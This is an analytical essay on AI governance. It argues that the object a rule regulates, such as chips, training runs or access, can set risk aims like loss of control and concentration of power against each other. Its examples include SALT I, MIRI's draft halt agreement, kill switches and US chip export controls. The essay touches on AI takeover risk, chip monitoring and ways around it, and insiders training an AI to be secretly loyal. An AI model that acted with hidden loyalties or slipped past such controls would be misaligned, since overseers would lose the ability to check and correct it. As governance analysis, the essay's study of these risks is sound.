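# Conflicts between AI risk aims created by the choice of regulated object

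## What an AI agreement can regulate, and when its aims conflict

Governments can try to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through national laws, export controls or international agreements. Any such rule has to act on something inspectors can check, such as computer chips, data centres or company records, because they cannot count dangerous intentions or ideas. A rule's regulated object is the thing it counts, limits, inspects or licenses, and its risk aim is the danger its drafters want to reduce. Drafters usually care about several dangers at once, and regulating an object that suits one aim can work against another.

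### Objects and aims

Developers train AI models on thousands of specialised chips. A government can regulate the chips themselves, as the United States did in 2022 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It can also regulate the data centres that house the chips, or the training runs, which are the long computations that produce a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that covered data centres whose linked chips could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. The order also required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequences.

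Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A law might forbid developers to publish the weights of models that fail a safety test, which would keep those models from becoming open-weight models that anyone can download. If the developer keeps the weights, the model is closed, and others can use it only through the developer's service. A rule can then regulate access by specifying who may use the model. The June 2026 US export order on two Claude models, made by the company Anthropic, regulated access.

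Developers are the regulated object when a state requires companies to hold a licence before they train large models. Research is the regulated object when a state restricts a line of inquiry or its publication. The US government tried and failed to do this with the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and Sastry and colleagues use the episode to show how hard it is to control ideas.

Rules on these objects aim to reduce five risks. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people cannot stop them. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. Racing is the pressure on states or firms to drop precautions for fear of falling behind a rival. Spread means that dangerous capabilities reach more actors, each of which might misuse them or lose control of them. Concentration of power means that a few governments or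 companies hold capabilities that nobody else can check. Preventing spread and preventing concentration conflict almost by definition, so some conflicts may come from the aims themselves and have little to do with which object is regulated.

### Why chips attract treaty writers

Much of the writing on AI agreements settles on chips, or on computing power generally ("compute"). Sastry and colleagues give four reasons.

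Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, in a building that draws a great deal of electricity. The kind of site used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably had a power capacity above 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres of that size existed that year.

Compute is also excludable. A chip is physical, so whoever possesses it can cut off a user's access, and two developers cannot use it at the same time. Once someone has published data or algorithms, however, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies.

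It is also quantifiable. The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the duration. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. If developers achieve 30% of that, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 40,000 H100s a little over three months. An inspector who knows how many H100-equivalents a site holds (the number of H100s that would match the total speed of its hardware) can therefore put a ceiling on what anyone could have trained there.

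The supply chain is also concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A few governments could therefore regulate nearly all the supply.

The paper rates compute high on all four properties. It rates algorithms low on detectability and excludability, skilled people low on quantifiability, and a finished model high only on concentration. These ratings are judgements, and some depend on market conditions that can change. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of ability each year, although the most capable models at any given time have continued to need the most compute.

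In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues warn that an authority that can cut off a reckless developer's computing power can do the same to a competitor or a weaker state. They call compute governance "a double-edged sword" that can prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they expect companies to try to use the regulator for their own ends. Entrenchment here means that the states or firms that hold power when a rule begins gain an advantage that others cannot later undo. A draft agreement on superintelligence that would gather AI chips into monitored data centres raises this problem.

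The warning rests on the general history of centralised power, since no mature system of compute control existed to study. In their summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and two other co-authors add that several of the nineteen contributors worked at OpenAI, and they call suspicion about this healthy. Those ties justify close scrutiny of the case for regulating chips, but are hardly grounds to discount a warning about corporate capture. The co-authors would still regulate chips, but they propose exempting consumer hardware, limiting what regulators may demand, and giving those affected a route to the courts.

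### What counts as a conflict of aims

Two risk aims conflict when regulating an object for one makes the other harder to reach than it would have been without the rule. The rule itself must cause the added danger. Three other kinds of disappointing result can look like such a conflict.

One is a gap, where the rule does nothing for the other aim. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train. A training cap (a limit on the FLOP used to train one model) set at 10^26 would not restrict a dangerous biological model of that size, so the risk of misuse from such models would stay the same. A separate rule could address that risk.

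A rule can also impose ordinary costs without increasing any of the five dangers. If cloud companies must check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute, the checks cost money and slow some honest business. Those losses matter in deciding whether the rule is worth having.

An enforcement failure is harder to distinguish from a conflict. Sastry and colleagues report attempts to evade the US chip controls by smuggling chips and by renting them in the cloud. To the extent that these attempts succeed, the controls fall short of their own aim. Evasion is also a form of displacement, in which a restricted activity moves to a place, input or form that the rule does not cover or regulators cannot see. If displacement leaves behind something that makes a different danger harder to manage, and that would not have existed without the rule, there is also a conflict.

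In every case, the choice of object or its design produced the conflict if the harm would disappear when drafters pursued the same aim through another object, or through the same object with a different design. Better drafting could then avoid the conflict. If the harm would return under any object that still served the original aim, the aims themselves conflict. A substitute object or design must still reduce the danger that the rule was meant to address, and it must allow verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Replacing a countable object with one that nobody can check may remove the conflict only by making the agreement unenforceable.

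### The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

Nuclear arms control is an example for which both sides have open archives. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Both wanted to curb the rapid build-up of long-range missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022), and they froze the number of missiles on land and at sea for five years. The regulated object was the launcher, either a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine. The United States kept 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement did not address warhead numbers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

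Launchers appealed to arms negotiators for much the same reason that chips appeal to regulators now. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), a panel that advised Ronald Reagan on land-based missiles, said negotiators had limited launchers partly because they were easier to count by satellite than other features of a missile. This mattered a great deal because the Soviet Union generally opposed inspections on its territory. But the commission said the limits also had the indirect effect of "encouraging both sides to build large ICBMs with many warheads" (an ICBM is a land-based missile of intercontinental range). A government barred from building more silos can still add striking power by putting several warheads, each aimed at its own target, on a missile in an existing silo.

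This was dangerous because it greatly increased the advantage of shooting first. Imagine two sides with 1,000 missiles each, where an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired everything could destroy at most 500 of the other side's missiles. With ten warheads per missile, it could target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and hold 800 in reserve. The number of launchers is the same in both cases. American analysts in the late 1970s worried about this kind of calculation. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes an estimate that 210 of 1,400 Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy about 90% of the American land-based force. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement for President Nixon, conceded in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that multiple warheads had "doomed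 the SALT approach".

Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues that the agreement "spurred the arms race". The title comes from Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unregulated would divert the competition towards them. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he expected the United States to stay ahead. The American lead in land-based missiles did not last long. The Soviet Union deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles in 1974, and by 1978–79 almost 500 of them carried more than 3,000 warheads.

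The dates weaken the charge. President Johnson authorised the American multiple-warhead programme in 1965, and tests began in 1968. According to Podvig, Soviet archives show that work on the corresponding Soviet missiles started in 1969 and 1970, and that planners wanted more warheads able to survive an attack and strike back. Podvig concludes that internal factors, "not necessarily" arms control, limited the scale of the programme. The commission observed that many warheads on a few large missiles cost less than the same number on many small ones, which gave both governments a motive unrelated to any treaty. The freeze therefore did not start the move to multiple warheads, but it made them more attractive by closing off the main alternative. The evidence does not show how much more attractive, and the effect on the Soviet side may have been slight.

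The harm was also smaller than people feared. Soviet missiles were less accurate than American intelligence believed, and Podvig calculates that it took until 1991 for their ability to destroy silos to barely reach the level American estimates had claimed a decade earlier. The fear still helped to justify a large American build-up in the early 1980s.

The case is fairly clear on the test of substitution, because negotiators could have regulated flight tests instead. Satellites and radar could observe these tests, and a missile with several warheads needs them before anyone can rely on it. Kieninger shows that the State Department, the arms control agency and Kissinger's own scientific advisers all thought a ban could be verified without inspectors on the ground. The opportunity was short, because once a side had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a deployed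 missile carried. The United States finished testing in the summer of 1970. *Artful Compromise on Missiles*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the 1983 commission proposed setting equal levels of warheads instead of launchers.

The negotiators passed over the test ban because Nixon and Kissinger wanted the new missiles, not because a ban would have been hard to verify. In 1970 the two men attached a demand for on-site inspection to their own proposal for a ban so that Moscow would refuse it. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), calls verification concerns "hardly decisive" and finds that hard-liners in both capitals wanted freedom of action. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) goes further and reopens the question of whether stability guided American arms control at all. Negotiators can thus favor an easily counted object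 because of what it leaves unregulated, and they may knowingly accept a conflict between aims that better drafting could have avoided.

### Eight cases in AI

The table lists the possible conflict in each of eight proposals, measures and disputes. Where misuse appears in both of the last two columns, a rule meant to hinder attackers might also weaken defenders. Intrusion software is used to break into computers, Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model, and Hugging Face is a company that hosts open-weight models for download.

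| Case | Regulated object | Aim served | Aim possibly at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering AI chips into monitored data centres | Chips, facilities | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
| Denying chips to rival states | Chips | Spread to more actors | Loss of control, racing |
| Low caps on training runs | Training runs | Loss of control | Racing |
| Pausing training and release while research and internal use continue | Training runs, access | Loss of control | Racing, concentration of power |
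| The 2013 export controls on intrusion software | Software, research | Misuse | Misuse |
| The June 2026 US export order on two Claude models | Access | Misuse, spread to more actors | Misuse |
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders | Access | Misuse | Concentration of power |
| The Hugging Face intrusion and the dispute over open weights | Weights | Misuse, spread to more actors | Misuse, concentration of power |

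## Gathering AI chips into monitored data centres, and who then controls them

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, published the text of a possible AI agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. Their main worry is loss of control, and the agreement's central prohibition is on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research that leads towards superintelligence.

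An outsider cannot easily tell what a computer is calculating, so the draft relies on controlling chips. Article V provides for chip consolidation, which means moving AI chips into declared data centres or monitoring the centres that already hold them, so that inspectors would know where to look. The draft puts two governments in charge of the inspectors, which would also give those governments a say over most of the world's AI hardware.

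### From scattered clusters to declared sites

Article V covers any cluster of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by fast connections, or work together on one task. Three servers with eight H100s each would therefore be covered if they were in the same building.

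Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 H100s partly because that many chips would need about two years to reach the draft's limit for a training run. Few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would not affect most hobbyists. A lower threshold would cover more of the world's chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may already be quite difficult to find.

Once the agreement takes effect, each government has 120 days to locate the clusters on its territory and bring them into declared sites. It can require owners to report their clusters, search sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. It then gives the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, which it updates at least every 90 days. Large data centres stay where they are, under their present owners, and admit inspectors.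 Owners of smaller clusters may have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. After that, a government must give 14 days' notice before any chips move, and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories, so that new chips go straight to declared sites.

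Article VII covers the separate step of checking what the chips do. This depends on knowing where they are, because an owner whose chips nobody had located could decline to install the monitoring software. Inspectors can install cameras, measure power use, and rerun declared work to check whether the operator described it truthfully. They can also require slow cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so a cluster with slow cables can run models but cannot train large ones. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues would be willing to drop the requirement to gather chips once the chips have secure built-in monitoring, and they think two to five years of development is the most relevant estimate for that.

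They also favour consolidation because chips in known places are easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement and rushes to build superintelligence. Article VII therefore allows remote switches that would let the agreement's governing council turn chips off. Sastry and colleagues were referring to this kind of power when they called compute governance a double-edged sword.

### The US-China Executive Council

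An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the regime. It would set policy and the budget, approve inspections at short notice, and appoint the head of the Technical Body, whom it could also recall. Every decision to act would require both members to agree, and either could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could change some limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

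Other countries that join accept the same inspections but have no vote. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions, and it can admit new members. Until it admits Canada, a Canadian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model (above 10^22 FLOP) would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at the site. The Technical Body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine, but the United States or China could veto those too.

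Scher and colleagues defend a council of two countries by arguing that no agreement would work without the two that lead in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They say they modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency board that oversees nuclear safeguards. That board has 35 member states, so the precedent is a poor argument for a council of two.

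Because the Council decides by consensus, neither the United States nor China could use it to switch off the other's chips. Countries without a seat, such as Japan or Brazil, have no such protection. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, according to MIRI, and during that time the Council and the Technical Body may act to make sure it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. On a plain reading of the voting rules, only the United States and China could block such steps against themselves.

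### The entrenchment argument

The worry that such a regime would entrench its founders rests on the premises that advanced AI confers economic and military power, that consolidation gives a few actors a veto over the use of that AI, and that those left out cannot build an alternative.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a state without its own frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy its data, withhold the best models or cut off service. If it does not, it may fall behind in industry, science and war. Much of this is a forecast, made by advocates of a plan for middle-sized countries to pool their resources and build frontier models together. But the commercial gains from AI are already very uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks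 AI hardware and the companies that use it, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The draft would stop much of the growth in power that Abecassis and colleagues fear, because no member could lawfully train a more powerful general model. But models that existed when the halt began would remain in use, and nobody could train a rival of the same size. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is over ten times the ceiling. The companies that own the best closed models would keep their lead for as long as the halt lasted, though open-weight models would limit it. In late 2025 Abecassis and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were three months behind closed ones for certain capabilities and more than six months behind overall. The premise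 therefore holds less strongly under a halt, but it gets stronger the later the halt begins, since the models left in circulation would be more capable. The harm here comes from the cap on training, and consolidation contributes to it by making the cap enforceable.

The Council's power to veto uses of AI would be most complete over new training. People could go on running existing models, and chip sales between members would be presumed approved. The Technical Body could also restrict how fast chips run and how they connect, and require operators to switch off hardware it cannot verify. It may apply different checks to different sites, giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive ones. Scher and colleagues include this flexibility so that armies and intelligence agencies will tolerate the agreement, but it would most benefit the states with the most military computing, which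 presumably include the two on the Council.

The premise that outsiders cannot build an alternative is doubtful today. The chips are hard to make. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC still fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that even Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. But a country can buy chips without making them. Abecassis and colleagues point to five planned European sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster behind it $20.6 billion. They think no single one of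 these countries could afford this, but a group could.

The draft would close that route. Neither a European-led partnership nor Google could train a frontier model under it. The rules on chip factories treat members less equally. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members, requires the Council's consensus, and the Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues have a good safety reason for the consensus rule. A country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, and its factories would go on producing for many years. But the rule would also let Washington and Beijing each block other countries from acquiring such an industry. This looks like the most durable advantage the draft would give them, because factories last much longer than chips, which become obsolete within a few years.

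### How much concentration the rule would add

AI computing power is already very concentrated. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of world capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The first two figures come from Epoch AI's dataset comparing the performance of known AI clusters as of May 2025.

The dataset misses many AI chips. It showed 231,000 H100-equivalents in China by October 2025, but Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000. Stanford HAI estimates the world total at 17.1 million, more than ten times what the dataset records for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined. Its country shares may still be roughly right. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These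 two estimates put the two countries' combined share between 82% and 90%.

The agreement would not change who owns most of this hardware. Two governments can already regulate the 82% to 90% of the world's AI compute in their territory, and the agreement would extend their reach to the remaining 10% to 18%. The countries that host this remainder would lose considerably, since they would give up sole authority over the only AI hardware they have.

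The United States now decides alone how its 72% to 75% share of compute is used. Under the draft, it would need a Chinese inspector's consent for every medium-sized training run on its own soil. China would gain a veto over five to seven times as much compute as it hosts. This would reduce what each power could do on its own and increase what the two together could block. Either government might reasonably see this as an improvement if it fears domination by the other, but a third country would have narrower options in both respects.

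Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership was concentrating quickly without any agreement. Article V would let these companies keep their chips and would probably bring them some business, because owners of small clusters would need space in large data centres.

Most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI. Much of the compute that inspectors monitored would therefore be unrelated to the frontier models that prompted the agreement. The breadth of this monitoring is a central objection to the draft.

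### The drafters' replies and the case against them

Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", naming the centralised infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They reply that owners would keep their chips and could go on using them remotely, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and control exports of sensitive technology. They add that shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency would reduce the danger further. Their main argument is that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its makers can control it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people will hold more power than anyone in history.

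Letting owners keep legal ownership of their chips addresses the objection about confiscation better than the objection about control. Owners who may not move or connect their chips without permission, or train a large model on them, have lost much of what ownership normally means. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States might consolidate chips using its power to take private property for public use, with compensation, so some American owners might lose their chips outright.

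The comparison with the present course is more persuasive, but it depends on how near superintelligence is and whether one company would reach it well ahead of the others. Someone who expects both within a few years could conclude that even a heavy-handed halt would reduce the concentration of power. If progress is slower and several developers stay close together, going without the agreement seems much less likely to lead to rule by ten people. The comparison also leaves out lighter measures, such as checks on cloud companies' customers, which might provide some safety with a lower risk of abuse.

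Opponents of strict compute control argue that it could itself cause an irrevocable catastrophe. They say that people would call a worldwide system of control over computing draconian in any other context. Those in charge would hold great power because the controls have to be severe and so much depends on computing. If a country's democracy was already weakening, its leaders could use the system to make their rule permanent. On this view, a permanent tyranny could be worse than human extinction because it could contain vast suffering, so the risk of extinction does not by itself justify every measure that reduces it.

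The opponents also reject the comparison with nuclear safeguards. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor the uranium and the reactors without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and the only way to tell a dangerous use from a harmless one may be to look at the work being done on them. The opponents know of no technique that would catch the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy. Some of them would still accept export controls and identity checks on cloud customers. The opponents argue that the danger grows as controls become stricter.

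The uranium objection is a good one, but it goes a little too far. Slow cables between chips limit what a cluster can train, and they reveal nothing about what its users run. Other parts of the draft are more intrusive. A developer who wants to train a medium-sized model must show inspectors all the code and data, and an operator may have to let them repeat its work. The slow cables would also stop helping if someone found a way to train with less communication between chips, which is one reason the draft would restrict research on training across scattered machines.

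The problem gets harder as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 0.6 after three years to give the same protection. After another year or so, the limit would start to cover ordinary home computers, since MIRI puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer machines. Scher and colleagues do not want home computers monitored and doubt that they could be, so they propose restricting research on algorithms. That would require a second system of control, over people and ideas. If algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions, a government would have to choose between letting the halt fail and inspecting much more of private life.

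A worldwide tyranny could work through the Council only if the United States and China wanted the same one, and their rivalry offers some protection against that. But a single government could abuse the system within its own country. It would have a register of every substantial cluster on its territory, with serial numbers, and a legal duty to investigate unregistered ones, which it could use to deny computing power to an opposition party or a critical newspaper. If that government were one of the Council's two members, the Council would be a weak check, because it could not act without that government's agreement. Such domestic abuse seems more likely than a joint dictatorship, and the draft only outlines safeguards against it.

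A different design would remove some of these harms. The Council could have more members, with a majority able to overrule a refusal to approve a medical or scientific training run. An independent court could hear owners' complaints. The duty to move small clusters could end once secure on-chip monitoring is available. Inspectors could still count chips after all of these changes. But any enforceable halt has to give somebody the power to refuse a large training run, whatever object the rule regulates. That part of the conflict comes from the aims, and the design can only affect how many people share the power and what they can do with it.

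### Consolidation that continues development in one place

Governments could also gather chips to continue developing frontier AI under a single authority. This would need similar buildings and inspections to a halt, but it would give the authority much more power. Under a halt, the authority can refuse others permission to train a stronger model but does not have one itself. If it continues development, it can still stop others and also has the strongest model in the world.

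A halt could turn into a globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues list the creation of such a project among the conditions under which governments might lift the restrictions. The Council would already be supervising the chips and have the legal power to exclude competitors. An assessment of how a halt affects concentration should therefore include what might follow it.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine a narrower version in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They ask how racing, power and security would change if the United States merged its artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects or closed all but one. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can.

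A merger would end competition among Western companies, which now gives each of them a reason to neglect safety. The gain might be modest, because regulation could also restrain the companies, and because rivals have some reason to examine each other's systems and compete on safety. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling chips might speed up the American project and give it a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous moment. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project, and a project that politicians had created to beat China would be hard to stop.

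The effect on the concentration of power is clearer. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice or expose wrongdoing. No competitor would force it to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government. Hadshar and Davidson think this would make a coup easier, partly because insiders could more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to them. The government could require the project to share its models with many companies and limit its political activity. They consider such rules less reliable than competition, because a government can repeal them, while companies with rivals must sell good products to survive.

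A single project is easier to secure in that it has fewer systems to defend and can draw on the government's best protection. But it is also a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services would attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single project would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

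They conclude that a single Western project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they stress their uncertainty. They also say that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. The piece is a rough research note and contains no model that weighs one risk against another.

Critics reply that an AI takeover could outweigh any harm from concentrated human power. A dictator who controls an AI is a danger only if people can control the AI at all. Hadshar and Davidson list this among the ways they could be wrong, and they put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others in the field. Whether a merger is worthwhile can depend on this estimate. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth and add three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and both outcomes are equally bad.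 If the takeover risk starts at 5%, the merger removes one point and adds three, so it does harm. If the risk starts at 50%, the merger removes ten points and adds three, so it is well worth having.

The critics have a reason to think a merger would reduce the takeover risk. Each project is another chance to build a misaligned AI, and one may be enough for a catastrophe. If five projects each ran an independent risk of 5%, the chance that at least one failed would be about 23%. But companies train their models in similar ways and would tend to make the same mistakes, so having fewer projects would reduce the risk by less than if the risks were independent. Forethought's doubt about China also remains. If a merger led both countries to race harder, it could raise the takeover risk as well as concentrate power. A high estimate of the danger from AI therefore supports a single project only if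 there is some confidence that it would be slower or more careful than several.

### Giving every member a way to shut the system down

Some advocates of centralised AI development would share the power to stop it. Under one proposal, called multi-sovereign deterrence, an international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few places and develop AI there. It could use its most advanced models only for limited purposes, such as making later models safe and building defences. It would lend compute to members for approved uses and could withdraw it from those that break the rules.

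The member states would have their own means of shutting the system down. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely, even if the organisation and all the other members objected. As a last resort, a state could bomb the data centres, which would be in remote places so that an attack would kill few people. These measures are meant to stop anyone from capturing the organisation and using its AI to rule the rest, because the rest could destroy the hardware first.

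Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a similar but more specific plan. Nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would fund the project, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in its data centres. Half of the computing power would be on American soil. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could pass any ordinary decision alone and block any major one, which would require two-thirds. The other eight founders would together hold 15%, giving the nine just over two-thirds of the votes, enough to pass major decisions without other members' support.

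Forethought doubts that the United States would accept kill switches in foreign hands. It mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only that share. This would be a much weaker check, because if the United States owned half of the chips, the other eight founders could destroy only their own half, which would leave the United States with the only large cluster in the project.

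Shared switches address part of the entrenchment argument, because they would give small states a power that MIRI's draft reserves for the Executive Council and make it harder for one government to take over a joint project unopposed. But a switch works only while the danger is still inside the data centre. It cannot recall copied weights or dismantle the weapons and surveillance systems that the AI has already helped to build. Members that relied on the organisation's AI for their hospitals and power grids would also hurt themselves by shutting it down, so others might not believe a threat to do so. A minority that cared less about the damage could use the same threat to extract money or favours from everyone else.

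Monitoring technology is a further obstacle. Scher and colleagues think that chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring. They estimate that something more secure would take two to five years, assuming that a state caught breaking it would face major consequences. The country that hosts a data centre would have the best opportunity to tamper with its switch. If the switch failed, the only remaining option would be a military strike, which could start a war. Few states could carry out a strike against the United States or China, so the final means of enforcement would belong to the countries that are already strongest.

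The off-switches suit a halt better than continued development. Under a halt, an unnecessary shutdown interrupts old models, which is expensive but does not make superintelligence more likely, so many countries could hold switches without weakening the agreement's aim. In a project that is still developing frontier AI, every shutdown might let an outside competitor take the lead, so members would be under pressure not to use their switches. Under both arrangements, the switches can only stop activity. A country that the Council had refused permission for a training run, or equipment for a chip factory, could use its switch to retaliate but not to obtain either one.

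## Denying chips to rival states, and losing sight of where chips are

MIRI's draft would make the United States and China joint overseers of the world's AI chips. So far the American government has used its influence over the chip supply to keep the best chips out of China. It wants to stay ahead of a rival and to limit the spread of frontier AI to governments it distrusts. But denying China chips may make smuggling profitable and give China a reason to build chips outside the supply chain that inspectors know how to follow. A later agreement to prevent loss of control or racing would then start with a poorer record of where the chips are.

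### The rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but it backed down in July. Since then the rules have loosened for chips shipped to China and tightened for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

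Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed sales of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify for this review.

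The stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will rent substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million on the scale BIS uses for chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s before the rule applies. At 30% of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take that many chips almost fourteen years. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It repeals most of an unenforced 2025 scheme that included export controls on model weights. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies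 from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

Congress may soon go further. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by 4 December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict more chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require a way to tell whether exported chips have been moved to unauthorised locations.

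### The case for denial

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave what is probably the best defence of the controls in July 2026. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers China the government most capable of this. He argues that China cannot overtake the United States without American hardware, because more powerful models take more compute to train and China makes few chips. He calls withholding chips and chipmaking equipment "the most efficient and direct way" to prevent this. Withholding them requires no agreement with Beijing and no knowledge of what Chinese laboratories are doing. It also makes it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law, which helps indirectly against misuse.

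Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. That was roughly 9% of the world total. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Smuggling has therefore weakened the controls but has not brought China close to equal computing power.

The link between chips and capability is looser. Amodei says that Chinese developers rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, and he thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. A lead of a few months might matter a great deal in a crisis, but it gives the leader little time to slow down for safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and although Amodei denies that this is his motive, others can check the figures on chip production whatever his motive is.

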